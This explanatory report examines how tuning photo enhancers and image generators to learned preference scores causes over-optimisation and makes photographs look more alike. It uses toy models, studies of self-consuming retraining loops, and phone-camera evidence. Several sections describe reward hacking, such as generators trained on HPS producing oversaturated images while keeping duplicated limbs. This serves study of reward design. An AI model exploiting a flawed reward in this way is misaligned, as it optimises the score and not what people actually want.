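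When the network raised its target score, other scores usually fell, so checking a second score can reveal that the network is exploiting the first. This works only if the two scores have different weaknesses. DISTS did not fall when the network exploited LPIPS. Both are neural-network measures, and the researchers suspect that their structures are too similar.

### Rewards for image generators

Image generators can produce a much wider range of results than an editor's sliders, and training can push them a long way towards whatever a reward scores too highly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPS, an earlier version of HPSv3, and GDino, which uses an object detector to check that a picture contains what was described.

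Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Training with GDino produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All the rewards left structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

Training with HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated and the structural faults remained. A sum of two rewards can correct a fault only if at least one of them falls when the fault appears. Hong and colleagues tested both rewards on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with visible faults. HPS was higher for the clean picture in 108 pairs, barely better than guessing, and GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143. Training on their sum therefore provides little incentive to remove faults such as an extra limb.

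Combining rewards with opposite biases does not solve the problem either. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes colour biases in several popular rewards: HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. Some researchers offset the oversaturation that HPS encourages with a reward that favours underexposure. Shen and colleagues found that this produces a compromise between the two biases without removing either.

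They also compared several ways of training the FLUX generator to raise HPS. Ten trained annotators and three experts assessed the results for 500 descriptions.

| Training method | Average HPS | Images rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised HPS, but people rated a smaller share of their images excellent. SRPO, Shen and colleagues' own method, left HPS unchanged, and people rated far more of its images excellent.

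SRPO uses HPS to score each picture twice, once with a desired quality such as realism added to the description and once with an unwanted quality added. The reward is the first score minus the second. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the reward stays the same, so the generator is not rewarded for making pictures redder. A bias that affects the two scores unequally still changes the reward, and someone still has to choose the words that describe the two qualities. Much of the improvement was in realism, which the researchers had chosen as a target.

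Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, an additional reward aimed at the structural faults. It uses a language model that accepts images to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, with a question that another program refined using about 200 labelled images. It scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs but was wrong on 39, and longer training could exploit those errors too. Adding it to HPS raised the average realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o gave these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than Shen and colleagues' human assessments.

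The colour results are more relevant to photo enhancement than the extra limbs, because changing exposure or saturation can't add a limb. A system that redraws a portrait might distort one, though.

### Over-optimisation without narrowing, and the reverse

A pipeline can exploit a score without making photographs look alike. Suppose three photographs have average saturations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the pipeline triples each value because its predictor overrates strong colour. All three now look garish, but the range of saturation has grown from 0.2 to 0.6. A pipeline could also spoil each photograph differently, for example by oversharpening a portrait and darkening a landscape.

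Photographs can also become more alike when the score correctly predicts people's preferences for every one of them. Say three pictures have average brightnesses of 90, 110 and 130, and the pipeline changes them to 108, 110 and 112. Viewers might prefer each new version, or see no difference in the middle one, and the higher scores would be accurate. The range of brightness would still have shrunk from 40 to 4, and people voting on one photograph at a time would have no chance to object to that.

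The two failures can occur together, for instance when a predictor overrates an orange tint and the pipeline adds it to every photograph. Over-optimisation can be detected by having people compare higher- and lower-scoring versions of the same photograph, but detecting narrowing requires measurements across many photographs. ATune's 9,253 votes therefore don't test its researchers' warning that automatic enhancement could make photographs look more alike. The warning could still be right even if raters had preferred every one of ATune's edits.

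## Why raising one score can make photographs more alike

This section uses toy examples with simple arithmetic and invented numbers to show when automatic enhancement would make photographs look more alike. The examples reduce a look to its brightness, or just to a name, so they can't show how much this happens in practice.

### A toy model of brightness

Suppose a preference score depends only on a photograph's average brightness, b. The score peaks at the same value, b*, for every photograph and falls with the square of the distance from that peak. A fidelity term of weight k holds each photograph near its own original brightness, b₀, much as NICER's penalty holds its settings near zero. The pipeline then looks for the b that minimises

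(b − b*)² + k(b − b₀)²

The slope of this expression is 2(b − b*) + 2k(b − b₀), and setting it to zero gives

b = (b* + k b₀) / (1 + k)

Each enhanced photograph's brightness is therefore a weighted average of the common target, b*, and its original brightness. Subtracting one enhanced photograph's brightness from another's cancels b* and leaves k/(1 + k) of the original difference. This applies to every pair, so the range and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

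The table applies the formula to four photographs with b* at 130.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 60 | 110 | 160 | 210 | 150 |
| k = 4 | 74 | 114 | 154 | 194 | 120 |
| k = 1 | 95 | 120 | 145 | 170 | 75 |
| k = 0.25 | 116 | 126 | 136 | 146 | 30 |
| k = 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 0 |

With k at 1, each photograph moves halfway to the target and the range halves, while all four scores rise.

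The penalty preserves variety only relative to the photographs the pipeline takes as originals. If someone runs the enhanced photographs through the pipeline again, the second run starts from 95, 120, 145 and 170 and halves the range again, from 75 to 37.5.

The result also depends on how sharply the score falls from its peak. Multiplying the first term by a sensitivity c changes the shrinking factor to k/(c + k). If k is 1 and c is 0.1, the photographs keep 91 per cent of their spread. A predictor that hardly responds to lighting, like NIMA before Fischer and colleagues retrained it, would do little to make photographs equally bright.

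If the score instead has no peak and rises by s for every unit of brightness, the best setting is b₀ + s/(2k), which brightens every photograph by the same amount. A shift of 40 gives 100, 150, 200 and 250, so the range is still 150. A shift of 80 would clip the brightest photograph at 255 and reduce the range to 115. Fang and Zhang's first predictor, whose score kept rising with saturation, would narrow the range of saturation in the same way, by pushing photographs against the upper limit.

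### When the target depends on the scene

The toy model's obvious weakness is that it has a single target, when a night street and a snowfield should not be equally bright. The Adobe patent *Automatic digital parameter adjustment including tone and color correction* (Gera, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about pleasing pictures of people indoors and of nature outdoors. Better evidence comes from the FiveK collection, where methods that adapted to each photograph predicted Retoucher C's edits far more accurately than an average adjustment did.

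If each photograph has its own target, that target replaces the common b* in the formula. Without a penalty, every photograph reaches its target, so the results are as varied as the targets. Variety falls only if the targets vary less than the originals. For the same four photographs, targets of 90, 120, 150 and 180 would reduce the range from 150 to 90, while targets of 40, 110, 170 and 240 would increase it to 200. Raising a score can therefore make photographs more varied, for example if the camera had exposed both the night street and the snowfield as middling grey.

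A penalty complicates this, because averaging can reduce variety by itself. Suppose the four targets are 110, 210, 60 and 160, the same values as the originals in a different order. With k at 1, the results are 85, 160, 110 and 185. Their standard deviation is 29 per cent lower than that of the originals, even though the targets vary just as much. The drop occurs because the targets and the originals are uncorrelated, so a dark original often has a bright target and the result falls between them.

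Learned targets are also likely to vary less than the right ones. Suppose people prefer a photograph of a street at dusk at a brightness of 80 and an underexposed photograph of a street in the afternoon at 140, but a predictor cannot tell the two apart. If the score for each falls with the square of the distance from its preferred brightness, the average of the two curves peaks at 110, and both photographs get that brightness. In general, if a predictor accounts for half of the variance in the right targets, the standard deviation of its own targets is about 71 per cent of that of the right ones.

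The same averaging happens across people. If half the raters like a portrait best at 90 and half at 150, their average mark peaks at 120, which neither group likes best. If both groups strongly dislike anything far from their own favourite, the average mark has two peaks instead, and the pipeline picks one of them.

When a pipeline adapts to the type of scene, a simple measurement can also miss the narrowing. Suppose two night photographs have brightnesses of 40 and 80, and two beach photographs have brightnesses of 150 and 210. A pipeline that gives every night scene 60 and every beach scene 180 reduces the standard deviation of the four only from 65 to 60, even though the two night photographs are now equally bright, and so are the two beach photographs. Someone whose album contains only beach photographs would notice a much larger change than the overall figure shows.

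### Liking one picture and liking a collection

People may choose the brighter image in nearly every pair without wanting every image to be bright. If so, a pipeline could produce an album that disappoints them even if its predictor correctly identifies which version of each photograph they prefer.

The argument holds only if people favour the brighter or more vivid version of a picture when they see two side by side, perhaps because a vivid picture makes its neighbour look dull. The pipeline must also apply that preference to each photograph separately, and people's enjoyment of a collection must depend on more than their enjoyment of each picture in it, for instance because they like some contrast between one picture and the next.

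Suppose someone gives an evening photograph a mark of 6 if it is bright and 5.5 if it is dark. They judge an album by its average mark, plus 0.6 if it contains both kinds. An album of three bright photographs and one dark one gets 5.875 + 0.6, or about 6.5. Brightening the last photograph raises the average mark by 0.125 but loses the 0.6, so the album drops to 6. A pipeline that works on one photograph at a time would make that change, because it has no information about the other three.

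Pairwise choices need not push every photograph in the same direction, because a good predictor could adapt to the scene. If people prefer a candlelit dinner to stay dark, they will vote for the dark version, and the predictor can learn to score it higher. But a rating of a single photograph can't capture the value a dark picture gets from the bright ones around it, so rating photographs individually is enough only if people's liking for a collection depends solely on how much they like each photograph in it.

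Nobody has shown which is the case for enhanced photographs. The viewer studies described so far asked people to judge versions of one photograph at a time. Evidence for the assumed taste for vividness is also mixed, since Kwon and colleagues' viewers favoured more vivid edits but ATune's raters did not reward the sharpest ones. A direct test would be to make two albums from the same photographs, one with the most popular version of each picture and one with a deliberate mixture of versions, and ask people which they prefer. The answer may differ between someone browsing their own holiday pictures and someone scrolling past thousands of strangers' photographs, because the second person sees far more of the common look.

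### Reward with a penalty for leaving the start

An editing model trained by reinforcement learning can produce several looks for the same photograph. Its variety lies in how it divides probability among them. To preserve some of that variety, training often maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

where p is the model's current distribution over looks, p₀ is its distribution at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over the looks the model now produces. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate.

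The best distribution has a simple formula:

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward for look x, and Z makes the shares add up to 1. The proof in *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on training generative models, substitutes the distribution on the right, q, into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when p equals q.

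Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it later.

If three looks start with equal shares and have exp(r) values of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, their shares become 27, 32 and 41 per cent with β at 1. With β at 0.1, the formula raises each value to the tenth power, and the shares become 1.5, 9.5 and 89 per cent. As long as β is above zero, no look that was present at the start disappears entirely, but a look with a share of one in a million would almost never appear.

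With no penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the third look, even if that look scores only slightly higher than the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to the aim of maximising average reward. The penalty only opposes the pressure toward a single look, and someone has to tune its strength.

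Some photo-editing systems are trained without a KL penalty. *JarvisEvo* (2025) describes a research system that edits through Adobe Lightroom and scores its own results. During training it makes several edits of a photograph, and part of each edit's reward is the share of the others that it beats on the system's own score. The researchers left out the KL penalty and found that training was faster and performance comparable, but this doesn't show whether the edits were as varied as they would have been with the penalty.

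A second training loop keeps JarvisEvo's scores close to those given by human annotators. This should make the scores harder to exploit, but they can still be consistently higher for one look.

### Retraining on the pictures people pick

The starting distribution has stayed fixed so far, but it changes if a company trains each new model on the previous model's output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people first select which outputs to keep for training, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each description and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The public collection JourneyDB contains pictures that users chose this way.

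In their model, a person sees K pictures and chooses each with a probability proportional to exp(reward). The next model trains only on the chosen pictures and reproduces their distribution exactly. When K is very large, one round multiplies each look's share by its exp(reward) and divides by the average, so that the shares still add up to 1:

new share = old share × exp(reward) / average exp(reward)

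The table follows the three looks with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5.

| Rounds | Look A (1) | Look B (1.2) | Look C (1.5) | Average weight | Variance of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.233 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 32.4% | 40.5% | 1.268 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 9.0% | 22.5% | 68.5% | 1.388 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 88.9% | 1.464 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 98.8% | 1.496 | 0.001 |

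Look C was only a mild favourite. People would choose it over look B 56 per cent of the time (1.5/2.7). After ten rounds of selection, though, it makes up 89 per cent of the model's output.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises in every round until it reaches the maximum, and that the variance of the weights eventually vanishes. The size of each rise depends on the variance, so the shares keep shifting as long as the remaining looks differ in reward. The variance doesn't have to fall in every round, and in this example it rises slightly at first.

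The theorem covers only variation in reward. If two looks tied for the highest reward, both would remain, in the same ratio as at the start. Repeated selection removes only the differences that affect people's choices.

The row for ten rounds matches the earlier result for β = 0.1. In general, t rounds of selection from a very large pool have the same effect as one round of penalised training with β = 1/t. Each round produces a model fairly close to the previous one, but the previous one has already moved away from the original, as with the photographs that went through the pipeline twice.

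Real users choose from a limited number of pictures. With only two candidates at a time, the same three looks would have shares of about 9, 23 and 68 per cent after ten rounds. Having fewer pictures to choose from slows the process but doesn't change the final result.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures, and they used simulated choices to select 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

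They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. The reward didn't specify a preferred class, but the classes still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A photo-quality score could have a similar side effect if it gave higher marks to bright, crisp scenes than to equally good misty ones. The experiment used generated pictures and simulated preferences, so it tests the mathematics rather than anyone's taste in photographs.

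### Mixing in real photographs

A company can slow or stop the drift by adding the same reference data, such as unselected real photographs, to every round of training. In Ferbach and colleagues' second CIFAR-10 experiment, using real images for two thirds of the training data kept the ten classes roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, worked out where such a mixture settles. If a fraction α of the training data comes from the reference collection and people choose from a very large pool, each look's final share is

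reference share × α / (1 − (1 − α) × weight/c)

where c is the average weight in the final mixture. The table applies this to the three looks, with equal shares in the reference data.

| Reference data in each round | Look A | Look B | Look C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 32% | 41% |
| 20% | 16% | 23% | 60% |
| 10% | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Even 10 per cent prevents one look from taking over completely in this example, but keeping the looks roughly equal requires much more. The reference data must also contain the variety the company wants to keep. Photographs that have already passed through one popular enhancer would stabilise the loop around that enhancer's look.

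For smaller pools, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles if the reference share is above (K − 1)/K, which is half with two candidates and three quarters with four. Whether it always settles with a smaller share is an open question.

### What differing tastes change

Zhao and colleagues also allow for differences between people, but without reference data their loop still collapses to the single look with the highest weight after averaging over everyone.

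*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it models taste differently. It assumes that each choice follows one of two consistent tastes, with a fixed share of choices following each. Zhao and colleagues instead give every candidate its own random deviation from the common reward, so a person who loves warm colours in one picture may not love them in the next.

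Suppose half the users give a warm look a weight of 1.5 and a cool look a weight of 1, and the other half do the reverse. If warm pictures rise to 60 per cent of the output, users who prefer warm looks choose warm pictures 69 per cent of the time, and those who prefer cool looks choose warm pictures 50 per cent of the time. The next model therefore makes 59.6 per cent warm pictures, and the share keeps drifting back towards half. Neither look can disappear, because each group always supplies half of the training pictures.

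A neutral compromise can still replace both looks, even if it is neither group's favourite. In this example, if both groups give it the same weight and that weight is above 1.25, the average of 1.5 and 1, it gradually takes over. Below 1.25, it disappears. Falahati and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation. Two distinct preferences preserved two kinds of output, but as the preferences moved closer together, the output collapsed to something in between.

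In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each simulated preference was for a different class of picture. We can convert the results to an effective number of classes, which is 10 if all ten are equally common and 1 if only one remains.

| Preferences used for selection | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 30 to 70 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 40 to 60 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50 to 50 | 3.0 |
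| Five, equally common | 5.4 |

In the second row, a taste that guided 30 per cent of the choices is almost absent from the results, so having diverse users does not ensure diverse looks. The proof guarantees that both tastes survive only if the smaller group is large enough to outweigh the other group's pull on its favourite pictures.

Variety can also disappear when pictures must pass two rounds of selection. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that filters its system's output before the public chooses from what remains. When the company and the public have the same favourites, variety disappears exponentially fast. When their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. When they have no favourites in common, the public can only choose within the limits set by the company's selection. An app that offered only the edits its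 own predictor scored highest would work like this, and its users' choices would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

A minority can also disrupt the majority's choices without preserving its own. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when a company pays people to make bad selections on a rival's service, but the same mathematics applies to sincere users with unusual taste. The majority's average reward still increases if the two groups' rewards tend to rise and fall together. If they tend to move in opposite directions, the majority's average may fall or oscillate, and adding real data does not guarantee a recovery.

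In all of these models, people's tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, any look with distinct features can then become the only one if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

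If tastes drift this way, asking people whether they like the surviving look would not reveal the problem, because by then they would sincerely prefer it. Wei and colleagues cite evidence for such drift mainly from studies of writing with AI, and nobody has shown that people's taste in photographs adapts as quickly.

### Whether any photo editor learns this way

No public evidence shows that any enhancement product retrains one shared model on the edits its users select, although some products have parts of this feedback loop.

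AI Enhance, a tool in Google Photos, makes several versions of a photograph and has the user choose one, according to Google's *Edit your photos*. This matches the selection step in the theorem, but Google's description of the tool does not connect the choice with later training. In 2019, Google asked Photos users which of its suggestions they found interesting, as Android Police reported that year in *Google wants your help to improve Photos smart creations and recommendations*, but those suggestions were collages, animations and albums, not changes of tone or colour.

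Lightroom has an opt-in programme that collects users' photographs and feedback for training. Adobe gives red-eye correction and the tools that select a subject or a sky as examples of what the programme could improve, but does not mention the Auto button. Adobe's general privacy terms also allow it to analyse content on its servers to improve its products, unless the user opts out. These broad terms are not evidence that Adobe trains Auto on the edits people accept.

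Personal models are the clearest case of retraining on a product's own results. Imagen sells software that learns to edit like a particular photographer. Its *When and how to train your Personal AI Profile* tells customers to upload their final versions of photographs the software has edited. Once they have at least 2,000, they can retrain their profile. Aftershoot's *Edits Gradient Light*, a promotional page for a competing product, likewise invites photographers to improve their profiles with automatic edits they have adjusted.

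These personal loops are less likely to give different photographers' work a common look, because each profile learns from only one photographer. A photographer who accepted nearly every automatic edit unchanged would still be training the profile largely on its own output, which could make their work more uniform. However, Imagen's progress bar counts the original photographs together with the new edits, which suggests that the originals remain in the training data. If so, a profile built from 4,000 photographs and retrained with 2,000 edits would still get two thirds of its training data from the originals, which would act as reference data.

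A looser form of the loop already exists among preference predictors. Ma and colleagues completed one round of it when they used an earlier predictor to select photographs for HPSv3. If later teams use HPSv3 to select their own training photographs, and others do the same with the resulting predictors, the same selection could repeat without any company deciding to build a loop.

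## What has been measured on enhanced photographs and phone cameras

No published study appears to have compared how much photographs differ from one another in brightness, contrast or colour before and after software edits them to raise a preference score. Researchers have measured related things, such as how much the scores vary and how many colours each photograph contains. Phone cameras have drawn many complaints and millions of votes, but their makers disclose little about how they choose the default look.

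### Scores that vary less

Talebi and Milanfar found that adding NIMA to their enhancer's training objective raised the average preference score of the FiveK test photographs and reduced the variance of the scores. The lower variance does not by itself show that the photographs became more alike, because very different pictures can get the same score.

Suppose NIMA would give a night street and a snowfield 5.5 each at their best brightness, which is 40 for the street and 200 for the snowfield, and lower scores the further they are from it. This is what happens if an enhancer gets both right:

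| | Night street | Snowfield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness before | 90 | 130 | 40 |
| Score before | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Brightness after | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| Score after | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The scores are now equal, although the photographs are four times as far apart in brightness. Conversely, an enhancer could give a portrait and a car park the same brightness, contrast and saturation, and NIMA might still score them 6.2 and 4.3, because its scores also depend on the subject.

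The variance in scores would also fall if the enhancer helped the worst photographs most. A badly underexposed picture starts with a low score and has more to gain than a good one, so correcting it raises the low end of the range. Talebi and Milanfar measured only the scores, so their result doesn't show whether the enhancer repaired faults or gave the photographs a common look.

### Counting the colours in a photograph

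In *Content-Adaptive Image Retouching Guided by Attribute-Based Text Representation* (2025), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a network to imitate expert C's edits. They counted the distinct combinations of red, green and blue in each of 500 FiveK test photographs.

| Version | Average number of distinct colours |
|---|---|
| Input | 19,835 |
| Network with one set of curves for the whole picture | 11,003 |
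| Network with curves that vary across the picture | 70,452 |
| Expert C's edit | 68,139 |

A global colour mapping gives every pixel of one colour the same new colour, so it can never increase the number of distinct colours. It reduces the number when it maps several colours to one. For example, if a curve halves the differences between midtones, neighbouring values such as 100 and 101 will often round to the same whole number. The full network can increase the number because it blends five sets of curves in proportions that vary across the image, so the same blue can become lighter in the sky and darker in a coat.

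Part of the gap between the inputs and the expert's edits probably comes simply from how Zhu and colleagues made the inputs. They report reducing the exposure of expert C's versions by 1.5 steps. In an ordinary 8-bit file, this squeezes tones that filled 256 levels into about 160, so many colours merge before the network processes the image.

Letting the curves vary across the picture produced more than six times as many colours, but reduced the squared difference from the expert's edits by only about 9 per cent. So most of the new colours must be close to existing ones.

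This count measures variety within one photograph, which is its main limitation for judging whether photographs look alike. The pictures in an album could each contain 70,000 colours and still share a golden tint. An 8-bit black-and-white photograph has at most 256 distinct values, yet a set of them can range from misty and pale to almost entirely black. The network also learned from one expert's edits rather than a preference score, so the study doesn't show how tuning to a score affects colour.

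### Brightness and colour across a collection

Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring variety across photographs by comparing the brightness, contrast and saturation of their results with those of expert C's edits. They divided each scale into 32 bins, calculated the share of each collection's pictures that fell in each bin, and added up the overlap between the two collections' shares.

| Method | Brightness overlap | Contrast overlap | Saturation overlap | Viewers' rating (1 to 5) |
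|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' system | 71.3% | 83.7% | 69.7% | 3.43 |
| Pix2pix | 92.4% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 3.37 |
| Expert C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.66 |

Pix2pix, a network trained on matching pairs of original and retouched photographs, reproduced the expert's range of brightness much more closely, but viewers rated its pictures no higher. Hu and colleagues attributed these ratings to blurring in the pictures. The result also shows that ratings of single pictures can be a poor measure of how varied a collection is.

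To get smoother histograms, Hu and colleagues measured 16 crops from each photograph instead of the whole picture. This mixes variation within photographs with variation between them. A collection of nearly identical beach pictures, each with dark rocks and a bright sky, would have a wide range of brightness by this method.

Another of their results shows how a pipeline can make photographs alike without a preference predictor. They found a sequence of operations that imitates Instagram's "Nashville" filter. The second operation divides the picture by its average brightness and multiplies it by 0.6, so photographs that average 0.2 and 0.5 at that point both come out averaging about 0.6. Later operations change that average slightly.

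*Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes a camera pipeline with a similar option. Its automatic exposure tries changes of up to 1.8 stops in either direction and keeps the one that brings the picture's brightness histogram closest to a fixed bell curve. Like NICER's initial brightness adjustment, this rule could make photographs more alike even without a preference score.

The settings a system chooses are also weak evidence of whether it makes photographs look alike. *ATune* reports the slider settings that Claude Opus 5 chose for 1,881 photographs. For the middle 80 per cent of its answers, Claude added between 12 and 22 points of contrast and between 6 and 18 of saturation, on scales from −100 to 100, so it increased each in at least nine photographs in ten. These consistent increases aren't evidence that the photographs became more alike. The photographs would converge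 if Claude gave flat ones much more contrast than contrasty ones, and the published percentiles don't show whether it did.

### Photographs that a score undervalues

Some evidence from real photographs suggests that a preference predictor might discourage certain looks. *Position* (2025), which argues that training on a universal taste narrows artistic expression, tested HPSv3 on deliberately unpolished photographs from AVA, in categories such as motion blur and image grain. For each photograph, the researchers generated a clean picture of the same content, then used HPSv3 to score both against a description that requested the blur or grain. HPSv3 gave the original photographs significantly lower scores, even though they matched the description and the clean pictures did not.

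A pipeline that maximised the HPSv3 score might therefore remove grain that a photographer wanted. However, the comparison was between photographs and generated images, and HPSv3 was trained mostly on generated images, so it may have scored them higher for their general polish. Scoring the same photograph with and without its grain would better isolate the effect of grain.

*EMOVIS* (2026) describes a system that adjusts camera processing to the mood of a scene. Viewers were asked to choose the best result for a cinematic story. They picked the adjusted version in 87 per cent of trials when its mood matched the scene, but in only 24 per cent when it did not, as when a sad scene got the "happy" settings. The same settings can therefore help one photograph and harm another. Viewers might be less particular about a holiday snapshot than about a picture for a film-like story.

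### A test with and without the score

A proper test would enhance the same photographs twice in the same editor, once with the preference score in the objective and once without, and compare the variety of the two sets. Comparing the enhanced photographs only with their originals would not show whether the preference score made them more alike, because a fixed brightness rule or the correction of faults could have the same effect.

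Talebi and Milanfar's experiment already has most of this structure, because they trained their network both with and without the NIMA term. Someone would only have to measure how the resulting photographs look as well as how they score.

*ATune* selects 13 measurements that would suit this test, though some isolate their attribute better than others. On a scale from 0 (no response to other kinds of change) to 1 (a perfectly consistent response), the brightness measure scored 0.17, colour temperature 0.20 and contrast 0.38, but haze scored 0.74, so a change in measured haze could easily come from something else. *CARDIE* (2025) adds a way to compare each photograph's distribution of brightness and its local variation before and after enhancement.

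Measuring each attribute separately could still miss some loss of variety. Suppose one photograph is bright and cool, one bright and warm, one dark and cool, and one dark and warm. An enhancer turns them into two bright, warm pictures and two dark, cool ones. Brightness and warmth each vary as much as before, but only two looks remain. Measuring the average distance between pairs of photographs, with both attributes on the same scale, would reveal the loss, because that distance would fall by 17 per cent.

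A collection of 500 photographs could be large enough for the test. If the measurements are roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation of an attribute would be accurate to about 3 per cent, so a fall of 10 per cent between the two versions would be unlikely to be chance. The analysis should also compare photographs within each type of scene, because those can become more alike even if the overall spread doesn't shrink.

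People would then judge whole sets. Each person might see two grids of 12 photographs, one from each version of the enhancer, and say which looks more uniform and which they would rather keep. Their answers would show whether they can see the measured difference and whether they mind it. Other people would vote on the same photographs one at a time. If the scored versions won those votes but people preferred to keep the other grid, that would be direct evidence that improving each picture can conflict with improving the collection.

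*ATune* says that its measurement code and the results for each photograph will be released. Anyone could then check whether ATune's edits vary less than the originals, but finding out whether a preference score caused any reduction would still require a version trained without one.

### Complaints about phone defaults

Phone cameras enhance a photograph before the user sees it. Google's Pixel phones take a burst of frames and merge them to keep detail in both dark and bright areas, a technique known as HDR (high dynamic range). In *Camera Looks may finally fix the biggest sin of Google Pixel cameras*, Bhutani (2026) complains that Google's aggressive HDR often makes photographs look flat, with artificially bright shadows and too much sharpening.

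The pictures look flat because the processing brings dark and bright tones closer together. If it raises a dark doorway from 20 to 70 and lowers a bright wall from 240 to 220, both keep their detail, but the difference between them shrinks from 220 to 150. Doing this to every backlit portrait and night street would give them a recognisable look. But the complaint is about the look of individual pictures, and Bhutani didn't measure whether Pixel photographs vary less than those from other cameras.

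The complaint has continued with the latest phone. In November 2026, *How To Keep The Pixel 11 From Overprocessing Your Photos* (Griessel, 2026) recommended a mode called "Minimal", which greatly reduces the processing.

Different phones can produce different looks. In *Interpretable Face Contrast Modeling for Smartphone Portrait Rendering* (2026), the contrast of faces photographed in controlled setups varies with both the phone and the lighting. Bhutani (2026), in *I tested the iPhone 18 Pro’s and Pixel 11 Pro’s photo styles*, describes the best phone cameras as having different "flavors". Photographs from one phone could therefore look alike even if photographs from different phones were easy to tell apart.

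### Millions of blind votes

The largest set of public opinions on phone photographs comes from knockout contests run by Marques Brownlee, a YouTube reviewer. His followers vote between pairs of pictures without being told which phones took them. The first contest had 16 phones and six million votes, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone X and XS lose to Pocophone and Blackberry*. Both iPhones lost in the first round.

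A year later, PetaPixel's *Annual ‘Blind Smartphone Test’ Proves that the Brighter Photo Always Wins Online* (2019) concluded that most people mistake brightness for quality. The contest doesn't establish this, because the pictures also differed in colour, sharpness and contrast. A brighter picture can also be easier to see on a small screen, so voters may have had good reason to choose it.

A knockout between 16 phones has 15 matches, so six million votes is about 400,000 per match, enough to measure the voters' preference to within a fraction of a percentage point. But however many people vote, each result applies only to the two pictures in that match and to the people who follow Brownlee. To find out what brightness contributes, he would have to show two versions of one photograph that differ only in brightness.

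By 2020, the contest had 20 phones and more than 10 million votes. 9to5Mac's *Comment* (2020) called it one of the most compelling pieces of consumer research on phone cameras, although its writer disagreed with the voters. PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You* (2020) quoted Brownlee as saying it "isn't a scientific test at all".

The votes and the complaints do not fully agree. Pixels were among the phones that stood out in the 2023 contest, which covered daylight, low light and portraits, according to Android Central's *Google Pixels and foldables shine in MKBHD's blind smartphone camera test*. Reviewers may have different taste from the public. Or a look that wins a quick comparison may become tiresome after a thousand photographs, though neither the contest nor the reviews can test this.

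Stated preferences differ again. In a poll that accompanied Bhutani's article on the Pixel, 68 per cent of voters wanted natural, realistic photographs and only 8 per cent wanted punchy ones for social media. Only 80 people voted, and readers of an article about overprocessing are not a random sample. Some of them might also choose the brighter picture in a blind test and consider it more natural.

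### What Camera Looks changes

Google's Pixel 11 has a feature called Camera Looks. Google's *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch* describes the "Original" Pixel look as "widely loved" but acknowledges that people have their own preferences. The alternatives are Natural, which has softer detail; Shadows, which has deeper contrast; Vanilla, which adds a warm glow; and six looks inspired by film. Users can adjust the contrast, tone and colour balance of each look.

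Some of these looks change how the phone makes the picture, whereas a filter alters a finished photograph. Google says it merges fewer frames for a less processed result and rewrites the tables that convert the sensor's colours. Android Authority reports that Google limits the HDR frames so that the film-inspired looks do not seem overprocessed. A filter could darken the shadows again after heavy HDR processing, but the picture would already have lost some of its natural contrast.

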